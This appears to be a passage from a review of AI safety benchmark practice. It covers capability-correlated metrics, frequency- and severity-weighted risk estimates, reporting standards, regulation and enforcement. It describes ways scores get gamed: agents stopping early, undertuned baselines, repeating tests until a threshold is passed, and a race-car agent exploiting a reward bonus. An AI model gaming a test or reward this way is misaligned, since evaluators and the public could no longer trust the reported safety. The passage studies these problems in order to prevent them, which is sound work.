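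Ren and colleagues doubt that good habits are enough without better tests. In early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures, some metrics adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later papers returned to metrics that rose with capability. Ren and colleagues expect the same pressure on any popular safety score that a developer can raise by building a stronger model. They therefore prefer metrics with the adjustment built in, such as root-mean-square calibration error.

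ELBench and an audit of agent benchmarks by Wang and colleagues have since followed the first recommendation by reporting such correlations. But the correlation for a new test means little until there are results from many models. A low correlation would also be a poor target on its own, because a noisy test has one too. The rule therefore needs a second number showing that a model gets about the same safety score when tested again.

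### From pass rates to estimates of risk

A test can be independent of capability and still miss most of what could go wrong. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (81%) cover only risks their designers defined in advance. Only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The share of answers that pass or fail is the main or only measure in 79% of the benchmarks. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. One author classified the benchmarks and another checked the results, and the team describes the counts as indicating trends.

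Safety engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to move towards this definition. Their first step is to adjust for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

The table applies this to an old model, Claude 3 Haiku. Refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and request frequencies come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The table uses the refusal rates in Yu and colleagues' appendix because their main table swaps the rates and results for the last two categories.

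| Category | Refusal rate (%) | Requests per million | Requests not refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1 | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8 | 7,900 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6 | 59,300 | 11,504 |

The model would let through almost ten times as many requests for sexual content as for violence, even though its refusal rates for the two are similar. Adjusting for frequency can also change which model looks safer. Averaged over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%. After the adjustment, about 20,000 requests per million get past Claude and 13,700 get past Llama, because Llama refuses more sexual content.

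A developer who wanted to improve the adjusted total would work on sexual content and could ignore self-harm. Weighting by severity is meant to correct this. For Claude 3 Haiku, violence and extremism would outweigh sexual content if they caused, on average, at least 9.6 times as much harm per answer. Self-harm would need to cause more than 1,000 times as much. The ranking therefore depends on judgements of severity, which are harder to measure than refusals. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users may differ from those of another service.

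They also try to put a price on harm, using copyright claims against a service with about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply five estimates:

- the chance that GPT-4 Turbo fails on a copyright-related attack, 0.6%;
- the share of queries that are such attacks, 1%;
- the chance that a violation leads to legal action, 0.2%;
- the number of queries;
- a typical award of $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. But the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to huge awards. If awards roughly follow a log-normal distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary average would be about 13 times as high, and the expected cost would be nearly $180,000 a year. They present the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows that a risk estimate can easily understate rare, extreme losses, which are the main concern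 in much of AI safety.

Estimates of total harm can also mislead someone who wants to compare models. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts was 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. GPT's total was higher because the team assumed that ChatGPT had about 20 times Claude's share of users. Its estimated harm per conversation was lower. The total is useful for deciding where an improvement would help the most people, but a leaderboard based on it would penalise models for having more users.

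Yu and colleagues turn their recommendations into a 37-item checklist and mark how much effort each item takes. Describing excluded risks takes little effort, while tracking real-world frequencies or working with affected communities takes a lot. When they applied the checklist to AIR 2024, it fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and failed 15. No item covers what score a trivial system would get, although that check takes a few minutes and would have exposed several of the failures described earlier.

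Ulurmak and Kurban found no shared standard that developers applied consistently across leading models. Companies differ, for example, in how many attempts they allow an attacker. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 64%, so two companies with equally safe models could report 2% and 64%. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want evaluators to set attempt limits in advance and report results for each one. They also warn against using a single safety score, and cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

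### Standards for disclosure

A reader can't judge a score without knowing what the system was designed to maximise. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and what evidence would change their minds. The designers update it as the system and its effects change, whereas a Model Card, a common type of summary, describes a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for several systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and a traffic-control project, and keep a public collection that anyone can add to. The main burden is staff time, especially for keeping each report up to date.

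Such a report could have helped with the simulated race cars that hardly moved, because its writers would have had to list everything in the logged return, including the bonus for acceptable camera views. But the report relies on designers to notice the problem, and Tetteh and Fleming noticed theirs only after testing the cars on the racing task alone.

Other standards cover language models and agents. STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it describe the questions, the grading and how testers got the best performance out of the model, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the test. They also report human baselines, or explain why there are none, and include a measure of uncertainty. The team consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and supplied a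 three-page template to make reporting easier.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), is meant for checking whether an agent's score reflects success at the task. It recommends that benchmark designers report statistical uncertainty, known flaws, and results for human experts and trivial agents. Testing a trivial agent has already exposed a flaw in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some tasks were impossible and the scoring counted an empty response as correct.

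The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. It recommends that evaluators analyse statistical uncertainty, share details of how they ran the test and limit their claims to what the test supports.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal force. Companies choose whether to sign, but following the Code is one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to make their evaluations valid and reproducible, with attention to sample size and statistical significance, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. They must also publish a summary if this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code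 in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code regulates how a company assesses its own model, so it offers little help to someone comparing two safety methods.

### Would the rules have caught two known failures?

CARLA's entrants could raise their scores by parking early, and CRAX's standard settings made several methods look much worse than they were. The table shows whether each rule would have exposed these problems.

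| Rule | Early stopping in CARLA | Undertuned methods in CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| More seeds and confidence intervals | No | No |
| Separate columns for performance and safety | **Yes** | No |
| Score for an agent that does nothing | No | No |
| Scores for the same agent stopped at several points | **Yes** | No |
| Equal tuning for every method | No | **Yes** |
| Several cost thresholds | No | No |
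| Full disclosure of code and settings | Partly | Partly |
| Correlation with capability | No | No |

More seeds would have made the results in both cases more precise but still wrong. The gain from early stopping was far larger than the noise, and running a method 20 times with a poor setting only measures more precisely how badly it does with that setting. Testing several cost thresholds would have produced misleading results for the undertuned methods at every threshold.

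If CARLA results had listed route completion and infractions in separate columns, readers would have seen that TransFuser++ completed far less of its routes when it stopped early. Stopping early also reduced the infraction penalty, so neither version would have beaten the other on both measures, but readers would at least have seen that the higher score didn't come from better driving.

A trivial agent reveals a benchmark's flaw only if it exploits that flaw. A car that never moves scores zero on CARLA, so the check that exposed the flaw in τ-bench would have missed the one in CARLA. To find it, the organisers would have needed to stop a working agent after one kilometre, two kilometres and so on. More generally, benchmark designers could look for easy changes that raise a score without improving the system, and offer a prize to outsiders who find them.

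Equal tuning is the only rule in the table that reliably catches the CRAX problem. Disclosure would have helped a reader who recognised that 0.3 was a poor setting or had time to rerun the experiment. Tomilin and colleagues found the problem themselves because they had fast software and no new method to promote, whereas an author whose own method ranked first would have had less reason to look for it.

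### Who would enforce the rules?

Peer reviewers can easily check whether a paper includes confidence intervals or cost during training, but not whether its authors spent a month tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning the others. Reviewers could ask for tuning logs, but few have time to read them. NeurIPS already makes authors answer a checklist that covers error bars and computing resources, though they may answer "no" if they explain why. A checklist like this helps reviewers see what a paper omits, but they still can't tell from it whether the comparison was fair.

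Leaderboard operators have more control because they can apply the same test to every entry, as RobustBench does. But they may depend on the companies they rank, and the complaints about Arena suggest this could make them reluctant to enforce a rule against a large company.

Funders could pay for work that authors have little reason to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests splitting a job when one part is hard to measure. A funder could pay one group to invent safety methods and another to tune the baselines and run the comparison, which would remove most of the temptation to neglect competing methods. Funders also have a reason to ask about capability, since Ren and colleagues argue that researchers may present ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. An independent test takes a larger share of a small project's budget, so a funder that requires one should pay for it.

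Regulators have the strongest powers, but their rules apply most narrowly. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, but it can't make robotics researchers tune their baselines. Companies can also meet a reporting requirement without improving the model. A flawed formula in a law might last for years, whereas CARLA's organisers could revise theirs for the next version of the leaderboard.

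### When the threshold becomes the target

Any pass/fail threshold gives people a reason to aim just inside it. On CRAX's easiest task of moving between goals, five of the constrained methods finished with average costs between 24.8 and 25.2, against a threshold of 25. Three passed and two failed by tiny margins because the methods are designed to end up near the threshold.

A team could exploit such small differences by testing repeatedly, without changing the agent or falsifying a result. Suppose an agent's true average cost is 25.2 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.3. The agent has about a 25% chance of scoring below 25 on any one test. If the team runs five independent tests and publishes the best, the chance of passing rises to 76%.

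A safety margin makes this harder. Yu and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators build in such margins, as engineers do, when they use a test to judge the risk of a real system. In this example, the operator could require the measured cost to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold, which means no higher than about 24.5. The agent would then have a 1% chance of passing one test and a 5% chance of passing at least one of five. Teams would respond by training their agents to a slightly lower cost, which is useful only if the cost measures the harm that matters.
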